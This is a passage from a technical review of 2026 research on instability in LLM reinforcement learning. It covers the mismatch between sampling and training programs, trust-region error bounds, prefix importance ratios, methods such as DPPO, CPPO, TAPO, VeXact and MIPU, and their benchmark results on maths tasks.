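| Prefix ratio | 6.2 | about 20,000 | about 400 million |
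| Product of all ratios | about 400 million | about 400 million | about 400 million |

### A limit that grows with the square of length

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, and Li, Liu and colleagues, in their paper on Trust Region Masking, write the error of the token-level objective exactly. For three tokens, the full product can be rearranged as

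$$\rho_1\rho_2\rho_3-1=(\rho_1-1)\rho_2\rho_3+(\rho_2-1)\rho_3+(\rho_3-1)$$

The token-level objective keeps $\rho_1-1$, $\rho_2-1$ and $\rho_3-1$ but replaces the ratios that follow each of them by 1. For a response of $T$ tokens, the error is therefore

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{sample}}}\left[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\big(1-\rho_{t+1}\rho_{t+2}\cdots\rho_T\big)\right]$$

The error is the improvement the objective predicts minus the improvement that actually occurs. An early token has thousands of ratios after it, while the last token has none and contributes no error.

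To bound the error without knowing the ratios, Li and colleagues also write it in terms of prefixes. For a given prefix, the current policy's choice of the next token has an expected benefit, calculated as if the sampling policy finished the response. The error at each position is the difference between the average of this benefit over prefixes the current policy writes and its average over prefixes the sampling policy writes.

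Suppose that the two policies' next-token probabilities never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over the vocabulary. With rewards between 0 and 1, the benefit at any prefix is at most $2\varepsilon$. Each earlier token can add at most $\varepsilon$ to the distance between the two sets of prefixes, so before token $t$ they differ by at most $(t-1)\varepsilon$. The two averages can differ by at most twice the product of these numbers, or $4(t-1)\varepsilon^2$. Adding this up over all positions gives the classical bound:

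$$|\Delta|\le 2T(T-1)\,\varepsilon^2$$

Li and colleagues evaluate the bound for 4,096 tokens. They measure the gap between the policies by the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the sampling policy's probability to the current policy's, and assume that it is at most 0.0001 at any token. Then $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.007, so no more than 0.7% of the probability moves at any token. The bound is still 1,677 at 4,096 tokens and 0.99 at 100 tokens, although the reward lies between 0 and 1.

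### From 1,677 to 4.1

The new bounds put tighter limits on how much the two sets of prefixes can differ. KL divergences add up along a response, but the total variation distance grows at most with the square root of their sum. If the KL divergence is at most $\delta$ at any token, the prefixes before token $t$ therefore differ by at most $\sqrt{(t-1)\delta/2}$. This leads to a bound that grows with $T^{3/2}$ instead of $T^2$, and to the value of 35.0 in the table below. The values of 8.2 and 4.1 rest on the fact that the prefixes cannot differ by more than the whole responses do. If the whole responses differ by a total variation distance of $V$, the error is at most $4T\varepsilon V$, which grows in proportion to length if $\varepsilon$ and $V$ stay the same. The bounds for 4,096 tokens depend on what one assumes:

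| Bound | Assumed limits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | KL divergence 0.0001 at any token | 1,677 |
| Classical | Total variation distance 0.005 at any token | 839 |
| New | KL divergence 0.0001 at any token | 35.0 |
| New | The same, and KL divergence 0.01 for the whole response | 8.2 |
| New | Distance 0.005 at any token and 0.05 for the whole response | 4.1 |

Li and colleagues describe the step from 1,677 to 4.1 as a 409-fold improvement. Part of the improvement comes from an additional assumption that the KL divergence for the whole response is 0.01, which means that the average token diverges about 40 times less than the worst one is allowed to. Without that assumption, the best bound in the table is 35.

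Even 4.1 is too large to be useful. If the objective predicts that an update will raise the success rate by 0.02, the bound places the real change between −4.08 and 4.12, but a success rate cannot change by more than 1. Li and colleagues call the bound non-vacuous, which is right in the narrow sense that a predicted gain above 4.1 would guarantee an improvement. The predicted gain, unlike the real one, can exceed 1, but it would not reach 410 percentage points for any sensible update. To certify a gain of one percentage point, the bound of 8.2 would need both of its divergences to be about 800 times smaller.

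A loose bound doesn't show that the actual error is large, because it covers the worst case, in which every deviation at every position pushes in the same harmful direction.

### Why the worst token counts

The new bounds depend on the largest divergence at any prefix the policies might reach, which can be large even when the average is small. For example, a prefix that occurs once in a million responses can have a divergence of 1 and add only 0.000001 to the average. Li and colleagues conclude that the worst token determines the guarantee. However, the second bound of Qi and colleagues does not use the maximum. It equals four times the sum of the expected total variation distances at each token, and is at most 18 under the assumptions that gave 8.2.

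Extreme tokens are also a practical problem, especially in mixture-of-experts models. If a switch of experts gives a token a probability of 0.001 in the sampling program and 0.9 in the training program, its ratio is 900. With a negative advantage, clipping leaves the penalty at its full size. (Li and colleagues give this example with the two probabilities swapped, which by their own definition would make the ratio about 0.001.)

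Masking that one token removes its oversized update but doesn't change either policy, so the bound is no smaller. The tokens after it also still follow a choice on which the policies disagree. Li and colleagues' method, Trust Region Masking, therefore discards the whole response if the KL divergence over the full vocabulary exceeds a threshold at any token.

But discarding responses doesn't change the policies either. The guarantee holds only if the policies stay within the threshold at every prefix they can reach, and in that case the mask has nothing to remove. Li and colleagues acknowledge this. They treat the share of accepted responses as a test of the condition, recommend keeping it above 70%, and expect the mask to help mainly by removing the most destructive updates. They also prove a guarantee without this condition, but it subtracts the share of discarded responses from the predicted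 gain. If 30% are discarded, the predicted gain would have to exceed 30 percentage points to guarantee any improvement.

They tested the method on Qwen3-8B-Base with competition maths, using vLLM for sampling and FSDP for training. PPO clipping made training less stable than plain token ratios. Masking by the worst token at a threshold of 0.05 kept training stable, as did masking by the average divergence at a threshold of 0.001. At twice these thresholds, each rule failed alone, but the two together worked. The threshold of 0.05 is 500 times the divergence assumed in the numerical example, so the bounds do not explain why these runs were stable.

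The worst-token rule rejects long responses more often, because each extra token is another chance to exceed the threshold. If one token in 10,000 exceeds it, the rule keeps about 90% of responses with 1,000 tokens, 37% of those with 10,000 and 5% of those with 30,000. Li and colleagues propose variants that average the deviation over the response. These treat short and long responses more equally but have weaker guarantees.

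### Clipping by how much probability moves

Qi and colleagues kept the token-level update and changed the rule for clipping it. Ordinary clipping depends on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, which is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved. If a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100 and clipping stops a positive update, although the probability has risen by less than 0.1 percentage points. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is within the usual range, although the probability has fallen by 19 percentage points.

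Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) drops a token's update only if the update would push the ratio further from 1 and the two next-token distributions already differ by more than a threshold. The simplest version measures this difference as the change in the sampled token's probability. A version that uses the 20 most probable tokens did about as well.

They tested it on the 1,460 solvable maths problems that an earlier team had used to compare number formats, with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. DPPO stayed stable and solved nearly all of them. Training with unclipped token ratios collapsed. To find the harmful updates, Qi and colleagues added one rule to the unclipped method, which ignored a penalty if the sampled token's probability had already fallen by more than 0.5 since sampling. This kept the run stable, although at most 0.5% of the updates met the condition. With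 a limit of 0.8, the run still collapsed. In this model at least, a small number of extreme penalties caused most of the instability.

The rule failed when Qi and colleagues measured the lost probability from the training program's recomputed value instead of the sampling program's. MiniRL, which clips relative to the recomputed value, collapsed in their tests, although the Qwen team had found it stable. Capping large ratios, which had helped Yao and colleagues, made training collapse sooner. Qi and colleagues suspect that the cap mostly weakens updates to rare tokens, whose ratios vary most. In another experiment, on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, removing the clip limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made learning faster.

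DPPO limits how far the policies diverge but does not correct the prefixes, so Li and colleagues' argument implies that it would be inadequate for long responses. In later comparisons by other teams, however, it did about as well as the better of Li and colleagues' two masks.

### The prefix ratio and its proof

Two papers tried to correct the prefixes directly: Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, in January, and Zhang, Ye and colleagues in May. Both prove that the right weight for token $t$ is the prefix ratio, the product of all the ratios up to and including its own:

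$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{sample}}}\big[\rho_1\cdots\rho_t\,A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t)\big]$$

The full product would also be correct, but it includes the ratios of tokens after $t$. These average to 1 for any prefix, so if the advantage $A_t$ and the gradient depend only on the text up to token $t$, the later ratios add only noise and can be dropped.

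Zhang and colleagues prove that the prefix ratio has lower variance than the full product whenever the policies differ on later tokens. When the policies are close, the variance of the full product is larger by a factor of about $T/t$, which is ten for a token a tenth of the way through the response. When they are further apart, the factor grows exponentially with the number of remaining tokens. The difference is small for late tokens, and the two ratios are the same for the last one.

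The proof needs $A_t$ to be the token's advantage under the current policy, that is, how much better the response would turn out on average if the current policy finished it. Neither team has that number. Like GRPO, both methods use the reward of the finished response, compared with its group, and the sampling policy wrote the rest of that response. The later ratios are then no longer pure noise, because they are related to the reward. Without them, the average becomes

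$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{sample}}}\big[\rho_1\cdots\rho_t\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y_{\le t}\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q_{\text{sample}}(y_{\le t})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t)\big]$$

where $Q_{\text{sample}}$ is the expected reward if the sampling policy continues from there. The prefixes are right and the endings are wrong. In the two-token example, the prefix ratio corrects the second token but still moves the first one in the wrong direction.

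So the proof no longer holds after the substitution. A derivation in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows where it fails. The derivation starts from the full product and uses the later ratios to convert the observed reward into its expected value under the current policy. A method that drops those ratios but keeps the observed reward skips this conversion. Restoring the ratios brings back the full product and its noise. The alternative is to use a critic that predicts the current policy's expected reward, though its mistakes can add bias. The remaining error is likely to matter most for early tokens, which have the most text after them.

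Zhang and colleagues' published objective differs from their proof in another way. Its gradient runs through the entire product, so the term for token 1,000 also adjusts tokens 1 to 999. If the objective were applied as written to fresh samples, the first token of a 1,000-token response would get 1,000 times the weight of the last. Lei and colleagues avoid this by treating the ratio as a fixed number.

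### Prefix ratios in training

Lei and colleagues considered the full prefix product too unstable to use. Their method, MinPRO, multiplies a token's ratio by the smallest ratio before it. If the earlier ratios are 0.9, 0.4 and 1.2 and the token's own ratio is 1.1, the weight is 0.44. A single low ratio thus reduces the weight of every later token. They present this as a way to avoid length bias, but the minimum can never rise as the prefix grows, so late tokens still tend to get less weight.

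They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on deliberately old responses, with 16 updates per round. The table gives the average score on seven maths benchmarks, in percent, by the number of updates between sampling and training:

| Method | 0 to 15 updates | 32 to 47 updates | 64 to 79 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.8 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| GSPO | 59.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| CISPO | 58.7 | 56.8 | 56.6 |
| MinPRO | 59.3 | 59.4 | 58.3 |

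With nearly fresh responses, the methods score within two points of each other, as we would expect from the first-order argument. With old responses, GRPO loses about 11 points. Missing prefix ratios cannot explain most of that loss, because CISPO also uses only token ratios and loses about two points. A more likely cause is GRPO's clipping, which drops tokens, whereas CISPO only caps large ratios.

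For the oldest responses in the table, Lei and colleagues also replaced the minimum with other summaries of the ratios up to each token. The geometric mean scored 57.3 and the arithmetic mean 54.0. The full product, which is the version their theorem supports, scored 52.7, about four points below CISPO, which ignores the prefix. The program capped all these weights at 5, so this was not a test of the exact correction, but it suggests that a capped product does more harm than the bias it is meant to remove. MinPRO still scored 57.2 when the responses were more than 250 updates old.

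Zhang and colleagues kept the prefix ratio, which is a product of token ratios, but changed how it is clipped. Its logarithm is a sum of $t$ terms, so its spread typically grows in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, and their measurements followed this curve. A fixed range of 0.5 to 5 clipped almost no early tokens but up to 20% of late ones. Their method, CTPO, widens the range as the response gets longer. The upper limit is about 1.05 for the first token, 1.65 for the hundredth and 88 for the 8,000th.

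The task was competition maths with Python as a tool, and responses could have up to 8,000 tokens. CTPO averaged 51.4% with Qwen3-4B and 58.8% with Qwen3-14B, compared with 47.7% and 55.5% for GSPO. With the prefix ratio but a fixed clip range, the larger model reached only 55.7%, so nearly all of its gain over GSPO depended on the growing range.

A July 2026 method by Li, Li and colleagues applies a rejection test to each token. If the token passes, the method treats it as if the current policy had drawn it and sets its ratio to 1. Otherwise, the token keeps its own ratio.

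### Limits that depend on position

If early deviations cause more error, a clipping rule could be stricter at the start of a response. In June 2026, *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues) derived such a rule. Its bound weights a deviation at token $t$ in proportion to $T-t$, the number of tokens still to come. The paper's method, CPPO, measures divergence as DPPO does and adds two constraints.

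The first limit is a per-token threshold that loosens along the response, but only by a quarter, from 0.15 to about 0.19 in the smaller models. The second is a budget for the total divergence of the prefix. Suppose the budget is 0.015 per token and all positions have equal weight, so that the first 100 tokens are allowed a total of 1.5. If their divergences add up to 1.4, the next token has the normal threshold of 0.15, but if they add up to 1.6, its threshold falls to 0.05. As in DPPO, the limits apply only to updates that would push a ratio further from 1.

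Mao and colleagues compared this with most of the earlier proposals on the same maths problems. The scores are average percentages over the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions. Responses could be up to about 8,000 tokens long, or 16,000 for the largest model.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
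| CISPO | 28.8 | 11.9 | 29.6 | collapsed |
| MinPRO | 27.7 | 11.0 | 29.7 | 48.1 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| Trust Region Masking, worst token | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Trust Region Masking, average | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

Masking by the worst token has the strongest theoretical backing, but it did worst by far on the largest model. This fits the rule's bias against long responses, and switches between experts probably make extreme tokens more common in that model. Masking by the average came close to DPPO.

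CPPO's lead over DPPO is more informative, because both methods used the same measure of divergence and the same basic threshold. Each of the two constraints helped on its own. The score fell when Mao and colleagues assigned the position-dependent thresholds to random positions, so the order of the thresholds matters, not just their variety. However, they picked each method's best checkpoint using the same competitions that the table reports, which inflates all the scores. The theory again gives no guarantee, because their bound on the error is about 290,000 for a threshold of 0.15, a budget of 0.015 and 8,000 tokens.

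In October, Cai and colleagues returned to reweighting with TAPO, which gives each token the geometric mean of the ratios up to that point. For the last token, this is GSPO's ratio. TAPO's clip range shrinks from 0.2 on either side of 1 at the first token to 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above at the last. CTPO's range widens instead, but both ranges change in the same direction as the spread of the quantity they clip. At token $t$, the spread is proportional to $\sqrt{t}$ for the logarithm of CTPO's product of ratios and to $1/\sqrt{t}$ for the logarithm of TAPO's geometric mean.

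Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on responses of up to 20,000 tokens, with eight updates per round. On four maths benchmarks TAPO averaged 41.0%, compared with 27.7% for GRPO, 35.1% for GSPO and 39.0% for DPPO. On four programming benchmarks it scored 58.6%, compared with 52.4% for GRPO. GRPO and GSPO eventually collapsed in the maths runs. The exact prefix product was highly unstable, and removing its extreme values did not prevent collapse.

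These results support the method more than the derivation behind it. The derivation requires the product, but the method uses the geometric mean, which is a biased substitute, just as GSPO's ratio is for the full product. RIPO, an earlier method from the same group that uses only token ratios, was half a point behind on maths, at 40.5%, and 1.4 points behind on programming.

### What the makers of large models use

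Reports on large models from this period describe simpler measures. DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM 5 and P1-VL mask mismatched tokens or responses, and several training recipes in Miles use R3. None of them weights a token by the product of the ratios before it.

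## February to June 2026: experiments on the cause of collapse

By the start of 2026, developers could delay or prevent collapse in several ways, but it was unclear why these worked. The disagreement between the sampling and training programs often grew before a run failed, but it could have been a cause of the failure or a symptom of it. Between February and June, several teams tested this more directly by removing the disagreement, adding errors on purpose, or changing the size of the updates.

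### Matching the two programs exactly

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (May 2026) introduces VeXact, a sampling program whose token probabilities match those of the FSDP training program bit for bit. VeXact runs the same model code as FSDP and, as Thinking Machines Lab had done, uses batch-invariant kernels, including ones for mixture-of-experts models.

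The team first compared VeXact with vLLM under REINFORCE, which makes one update per batch and has no importance ratios or clipping that could hide the effect of a mismatch. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on maths problems, with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. The vLLM run improved at first but began to decline after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its score on AIME 2024 from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. Qwen3-1.7B, which has no experts, was also much more stable with VeXact.

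Both runs gave each response a single score and computed updates token by token, but only one failed. Those two features are therefore not enough to cause collapse, even in a mixture-of-experts model with long responses. The FP16 experiments had shown the same for a small model. At 30 billion weights, however, the evidence is a single pair of runs. The comparison also doesn't show how the disagreement causes collapse, because VeXact removes both the bias and the oversized gradients that come with it.

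### How the GRPO runs failed

GRPO's ratio can take a token's old probability from either program. With recomputation, the training program calculates this probability again. With bypass, GRPO uses the probability that the sampling program recorded. The VeXact team tried both on Qwen3-1.7B, with four updates per round and the 1,460 solvable problems from the FP16 experiments:

| Sampling program | Source of the old probabilities | Training reward |
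|---|---|---|
| VeXact | Either, since they are identical | About 0.93, stable |
| vLLM | Training program (recomputation) | From 0.87 to about 0.40 by step 650, a partial recovery, then near zero after step 1,665 |
| vLLM | Sampling program (bypass) | Falls to about 0.4 but not to zero |

VeXact was also more stable with two other random seeds, with another set of problems and with a small Llama model.

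To see how recomputation affects the updates, the team calculated $-(\rho_t-1)A_t$ for each token that GRPO did not clip. This is the token's share of the loss, shifted so that it is zero when the ratio is 1. With the sampling program's old probabilities, the values stayed near zero. With the recomputed probabilities, they separated by the sign of the advantage, and tokens with a negative advantage shifted further upwards. For a token with an advantage of −1, a value of 0.01 means a ratio of 1.01, so its penalty counts 1% more than it should. Pure noise would scatter the values without separating them by the sign of the advantage, so the separation is evidence of bias.

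The team explains the bypass failure differently. The gradient raises or lowers the probability that the training program computes for a token, but the same change to the weights may not move the sampling program's probability in the same direction. During the first ten steps of a run on grade-school maths, 17.3% of token probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage, compared with none under VeXact. The zero is surprising because all tokens share the same weights, so an update for one can easily push another the wrong way. The 17.3% includes changes of any size, so many of them may be tiny.

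The team then looked for corrections that would bring an ordinary run close to the matched one. Discarding whole responses worked better when the rule measured how far the two programs disagreed at the old weights than when it measured how far the current policy had moved from the sampling policy. The run that combined the better rule with TIS, which here capped each token's correction at 2, tracked the VeXact run most closely. Without a matched run for comparison, developers have to guess these thresholds.

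The success of TIS weakens the team's explanation of the bypass failure, because TIS also takes its gradient from the training program. Clipping may be the larger problem. Yao and colleagues had found that, with bypass, it can drop tokens before the policy has changed. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared bypass and TIS with 8-bit sampling. Bypass, which clips the combined ratio, dropped far more tokens than TIS, and its run never learned steadily.

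### A biased objective

In February 2026, Dong, Fu and colleagues proposed in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* that biased token weights make the mismatch grow. They call this objective-level hacking, by analogy with reward hacking, because the model exploits a flaw in the formula that training maximises.

Write $X_{i,t}=\rho_{i,t}A_i/(G|y_i|)$ for a token's contribution to the GRPO objective, leaving out clipping. Let $w_{i,t}$ be its probability in the training program divided by its probability in the sampling program, at the same old weights. Because the sampling program draws the tokens, each contribution counts $1/w_{i,t}$ times as much as it should. Under the training program's probabilities, $1/w_{i,t}$ averages 1 at every prefix, so the error in the objective is approximately a sum of covariances:

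$$\Delta J(\theta)\simeq\sum_{i,t}\text{Cov}_{\text{train}}\big(X_{i,t}(\theta),\ 1/w_{i,t}\big)$$

The objective is biased to the extent that the sampling program draws tokens with high contributions too often and tokens with low contributions too rarely. If the disagreement between the two programs over a token's probability is unrelated to the token's contribution, the covariance is zero and the disagreement adds only noise. Suppose the training program gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.50 each, the sampling program gives them 0.52 and 0.48, and their contributions are 0.75 and −0.25. The correct average is 0.25, but the sampled average is 0.27, and the difference of 0.02 is the covariance.

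Dong and colleagues argue that the model can increase this extra term by making the two programs disagree more on tokens with a high advantage. The formula alone does not establish this, because the ratio $w_{i,t}$ depends on the old weights and is held fixed when the gradient is computed. The gradient therefore has no term for widening the gap, and only their experiments support the link between a biased objective and a growing mismatch.

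The experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on maths, with four updates per round and responses of up to about 8,000 tokens. The mismatch was measured as the standard deviation of $w_{i,t}$ over all tokens in a step. TIS markedly slowed the growth of this mismatch. Since TIS corrects the objective and leaves both programs unchanged, this suggests that the biased objective caused part of the growth.

Clipping had an unexpected effect. Dong and colleagues kept the lower edge of the clip range at 0.8 and varied the upper edge. The tighter the range was, the faster the mismatch grew:

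| Clipping | Upper edge | Share clipped at step 4 | Share clipped at step 400 | Growth of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By token | 1.28 | 0.15% | 0.13% | Slowest of the three |
| By token | 1.24 | 0.19% | 0.28% | Faster |
| By token | 1.20 | 0.24% | 0.35% | Fastest |
| By response (GSPO) | 1.0004 | 15.3% | 8.5% | No abnormal growth |

GSPO discards far more tokens, but it always discards whole responses, so the contrast supports the idea that uneven weights within a response are the problem. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of uneven weights, because GSPO also replaces the token ratios that weight the remaining tokens. YSS and colleagues note that in their earlier experiments, training was sometimes more stable with tighter clipping and sometimes less.

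### Biased weights against random weights

The most direct comparison of bias and noise in these experiments starts from the stable GSPO run. Dong and colleagues changed the weights of tokens to which the training program gave a probability below 0.1, and in a separate run they multiplied every token's weight by random noise:

| Change to the token weights | Abnormal growth of the mismatch |
|---|---|
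| None | No |
| Rare tokens multiplied by 1.2, 2 or 3 | Yes, and faster with a larger factor |
| Rare tokens multiplied by 0 | Yes |
| Every token multiplied by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2 | No |

With extra weight on rare tokens, performance also declined and did not recover. The fairest comparison is between the runs with a factor of 1.2 and with random factors, since both change a typical affected weight by about 0.2. Only the systematic factor of 1.2 brought the mismatch back, although it affected fewer tokens.

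The random factors, however, had an average square of 1.04, so they made the updates only about 4% noisier. Real corrections can be much noisier. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* measured the disagreement in a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning and found that with exact token ratios, the average squared weight would exceed 22, mostly because of a few extreme tokens. The control therefore shows that mild, independent noise is harmless in this setting, but it does not show whether rare, very large errors are also harmless.

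The same paper gives an example of small biases doing harm. Its log-odds cap becomes so tight on the most confident tokens that it acts on rounding errors, and average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0% until the team loosened the cap on those tokens. The cap lowers ratios above 1 but leaves those below 1 alone, so rounding errors that would otherwise have cancelled out probably became a small bias on a great many tokens.

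Uneven weights are not always harmful, though. YSS and colleagues estimated how much each token's update would raise or lower the policy's entropy, and dropped the updates that would raise it most. This kept training stable in all four settings. When they also dropped the updates that would lower entropy most, every run collapsed earlier than with no filter. Gemma3-4B on MATH-500, for example, collapsed at around step 250 instead of 500.

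Both filters bias the objective, and the one that removed more updates did worse. In these models, the effect of uneven weights depends on which tokens they favour. The models in that experiment have no experts, and Dong and colleagues found such models less sensitive. The mismatch grew by about 2% in a seven-billion-parameter model without experts, compared with 88% in the mixture-of-experts model over the same period. Tripling the weight of rare tokens still increased the smaller model's mismatch and reduced its performance.

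Dong and colleagues also propose an explanation for why going back to an earlier checkpoint often fails to rescue a run. The sampling program draws a rare token more often when it overestimates that token's probability. The rare tokens in the training data are therefore disproportionately ones on which the programs disagree. This selection effect grows as the disagreement grows, and it distorts the weights further. The loop could start before the reward falls, so a checkpoint that looks healthy might already be affected.

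### Smaller updates

*Beyond Precision*, also from February, attributes the growing mismatch to how training changes the weights. Its main evidence comes from varying the learning rate, which scales every change to the weights. The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths with one update per round. Around step 300, accuracy collapsed and the mismatch jumped, while the gradient grew. The paper argues that the true gradient should shrink as a model fits its training data, so a growing gradient must consist mostly of noise. Cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch low.

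A standard inequality shows why smaller steps help against noise. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, $g$ the true gradient, $b$ the bias of its estimate, $V$ the variance of that estimate and $L$ a limit on how sharply the objective curves. The expected gain from one step is at least

$$\eta\Big(1-\frac{L\eta}{2}\Big)\|g\|^2+\eta(1-L\eta)\langle g,b\rangle-\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\big(V+\|b\|^2\big)$$

For small steps, halving $\eta$ roughly halves the first term, which is the real progress, and quarters the last term, which contains the noise. The middle term, which comes from bias along or against the gradient, shrinks only as fast as the progress. If the bias opposes the gradient strongly enough, the policy gets worse at any learning rate.

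A lower learning rate could prevent collapse by reducing either noise or bias, so changing it does not show which one is the cause. The bias depends on the disagreement between the programs, and smaller steps kept that disagreement low. The growing gradient does not identify the cause either, because the team did not measure its noise separately and a biased gradient can also grow.

Training at the low rate throughout would be slow, so the team kept the normal rate at first, then halved it at regular intervals until it reached a tenth of its starting value. This schedule stabilised training for Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base and raised their best scores. Of the importance corrections they tried on the smaller model, only TIS with token weights prevented collapse. Most of the others delayed collapse but then failed more completely than the uncorrected run.

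FP16 did not prevent collapse here, although it had done so in the experiments of October 2025. The same schedule stabilised the FP16 run as well. FP16 reduces the disagreement but does not remove it. A run in this setting with exactly matched programs would show whether noise and large steps can cause the collapse by themselves.

A lower learning rate is not always enough to keep training stable. When Liang and colleagues used 8-bit sampling, which enlarges the mismatch, the same kind of learning-rate schedule improved scores, but the runs later deteriorated. VeXact's matched runs stayed stable at the settings where the ordinary ones failed. A possible explanation for both findings is that the mismatch between the programs starts the instability and large updates make it worse.

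### Improving the policy that people use

In June, Liang and colleagues argued that most remedies aim at the wrong target. They try to improve the policy as the training program computes it, but the sampling program writes the next responses and serves the finished model. Write $J_{\text{sample}}$ and $J_{\text{train}}$ for the expected reward under each program's probabilities, and $k$ for the number of the update. The change that matters is

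$$J_{\text{sample}}^{k+1}-J_{\text{sample}}^{k}=\big(J_{\text{sample}}^{k+1}-J_{\text{train}}^{k+1}\big)+\big(J_{\text{train}}^{k+1}-J_{\text{train}}^{k}\big)+\big(J_{\text{train}}^{k}-J_{\text{sample}}^{k}\big)$$

Suppose an update raises the expected reward from 0.61 to 0.64 in the training program but lowers it from 0.60 to 0.59 in the sampling program. The three terms are −0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. They sum to −0.01, so the deployed policy gets worse even though the middle term is positive. With VeXact, the outer two terms are always zero.

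Their method, MIPU, proposes each update with TIS and then tests it. The sampling program receives the new weights and answers a set of validation problems. If the training program gives the better answers more probability, relative to the sampling program, by more than a set margin, MIPU restores the previous weights. The test is a rough proxy and does not guarantee improvement. With 8-bit sampling, the average scores on five maths benchmarks were as follows, in percent:

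| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | Stable to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.4 | 50.9 | No |
| GRPO, masking tokens with large ratios | 63.4 | 51.7 | No |
| GRPO with a falling learning rate | 65.7 | 52.2 | No |
| MIPU | 66.7 | 54.0 | Yes |

MIPU might have worked only because rejecting many updates slows training. To check this, Liang and colleagues ran a control that rejected updates at random. The control rejected 67.0% of updates and still collapsed, while a run using MIPU's test without TIS rejected 53.5% and stayed stable. Stability therefore depended more on which updates were rejected than on how many. The control does not rule out the learning-rate explanation, because the accepted updates kept their full size.

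In *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) subtracted the difference between the two programs' probabilities from each token's advantage. A token with an advantage of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5 would thus get 0.3. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, this penalty prevented collapse but slowed learning and lowered the final score. Penalizing only differences above a threshold worked better, unless the threshold was too high. Small disagreements therefore seem to do little harm, and using the reward to force them towards zero impairs learning. VeXact avoids this problem because it leaves the reward alone.

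### Does response length matter?

None of these experiments varies only the length of responses. The VeXact team used limits of 8,192 and 20,480 tokens, but with different models, problems and batch sizes. Dong and colleagues and *Beyond Precision* each used a single limit throughout.

Indirect evidence suggests that longer responses may contribute to collapse. In the *Beyond Precision* runs, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100, and Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed about 200 steps later. The paper's upper limit on the gradient error also grows with the square of the length, like the classical bound. But the policy changed in many other ways during those 200 steps.

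Response length can also result from the training method. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) describes a run with RLOO in which responses grew extremely long and filled with padding. It suggests this happened because clipping whole responses removes long ones more often, so wrong answers are penalized less often when they are long. A method designed to clip short and long responses at the same rate kept length under control.

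A direct test would train one model on the same problems at several length limits, using both matched and ordinary programs at each limit. If raising the limit made only the ordinary runs fail sooner, this would show that length makes the mismatch more dangerous. The matched runs are necessary because a length limit also changes which responses earn a reward.

### Warning signs

Verma writes that most failed runs show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. The signs include a sudden jump in the gradient or in the distance from the reference model, and rewards within each group becoming nearly equal. For models that use tools, another early sign is a rising share of outputs that the software cannot read.

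Entropy is harder to interpret. Verma warns of a steady fall from about 0.4 to below 0.05, while YSS and colleagues saw a sharp rise in all four of their collapses. Dong and colleagues observed both patterns. A large change in either direction is a reason to look more closely. In Dong and colleagues' runs, the mismatch between the programs grew visibly before either entropy or the gradient looked abnormal.

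*Beyond Precision* sets the interval for halving the learning rate to 1.8 times the step at which response length suddenly grows, a factor based on only two models. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this growth came at about step 110. Intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented collapse, while an interval of 250 steps only delayed it.

The average difference in token probabilities between the sampling and training programs can hide large differences on a few tokens. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, traces many failures to one or a few such tokens in a response. Such a token might have a probability above 0.4 in the sampling program and 0.01 in the training program, while the probabilities of the other tokens differ by about 0.001. If one token in 10,000 differs by 0.4, the average difference rises only from 0.001 to 0.00104. The report instead counts the responses that contain at least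 one token with a difference above 0.4. This count rose together with entropy and the gradient.

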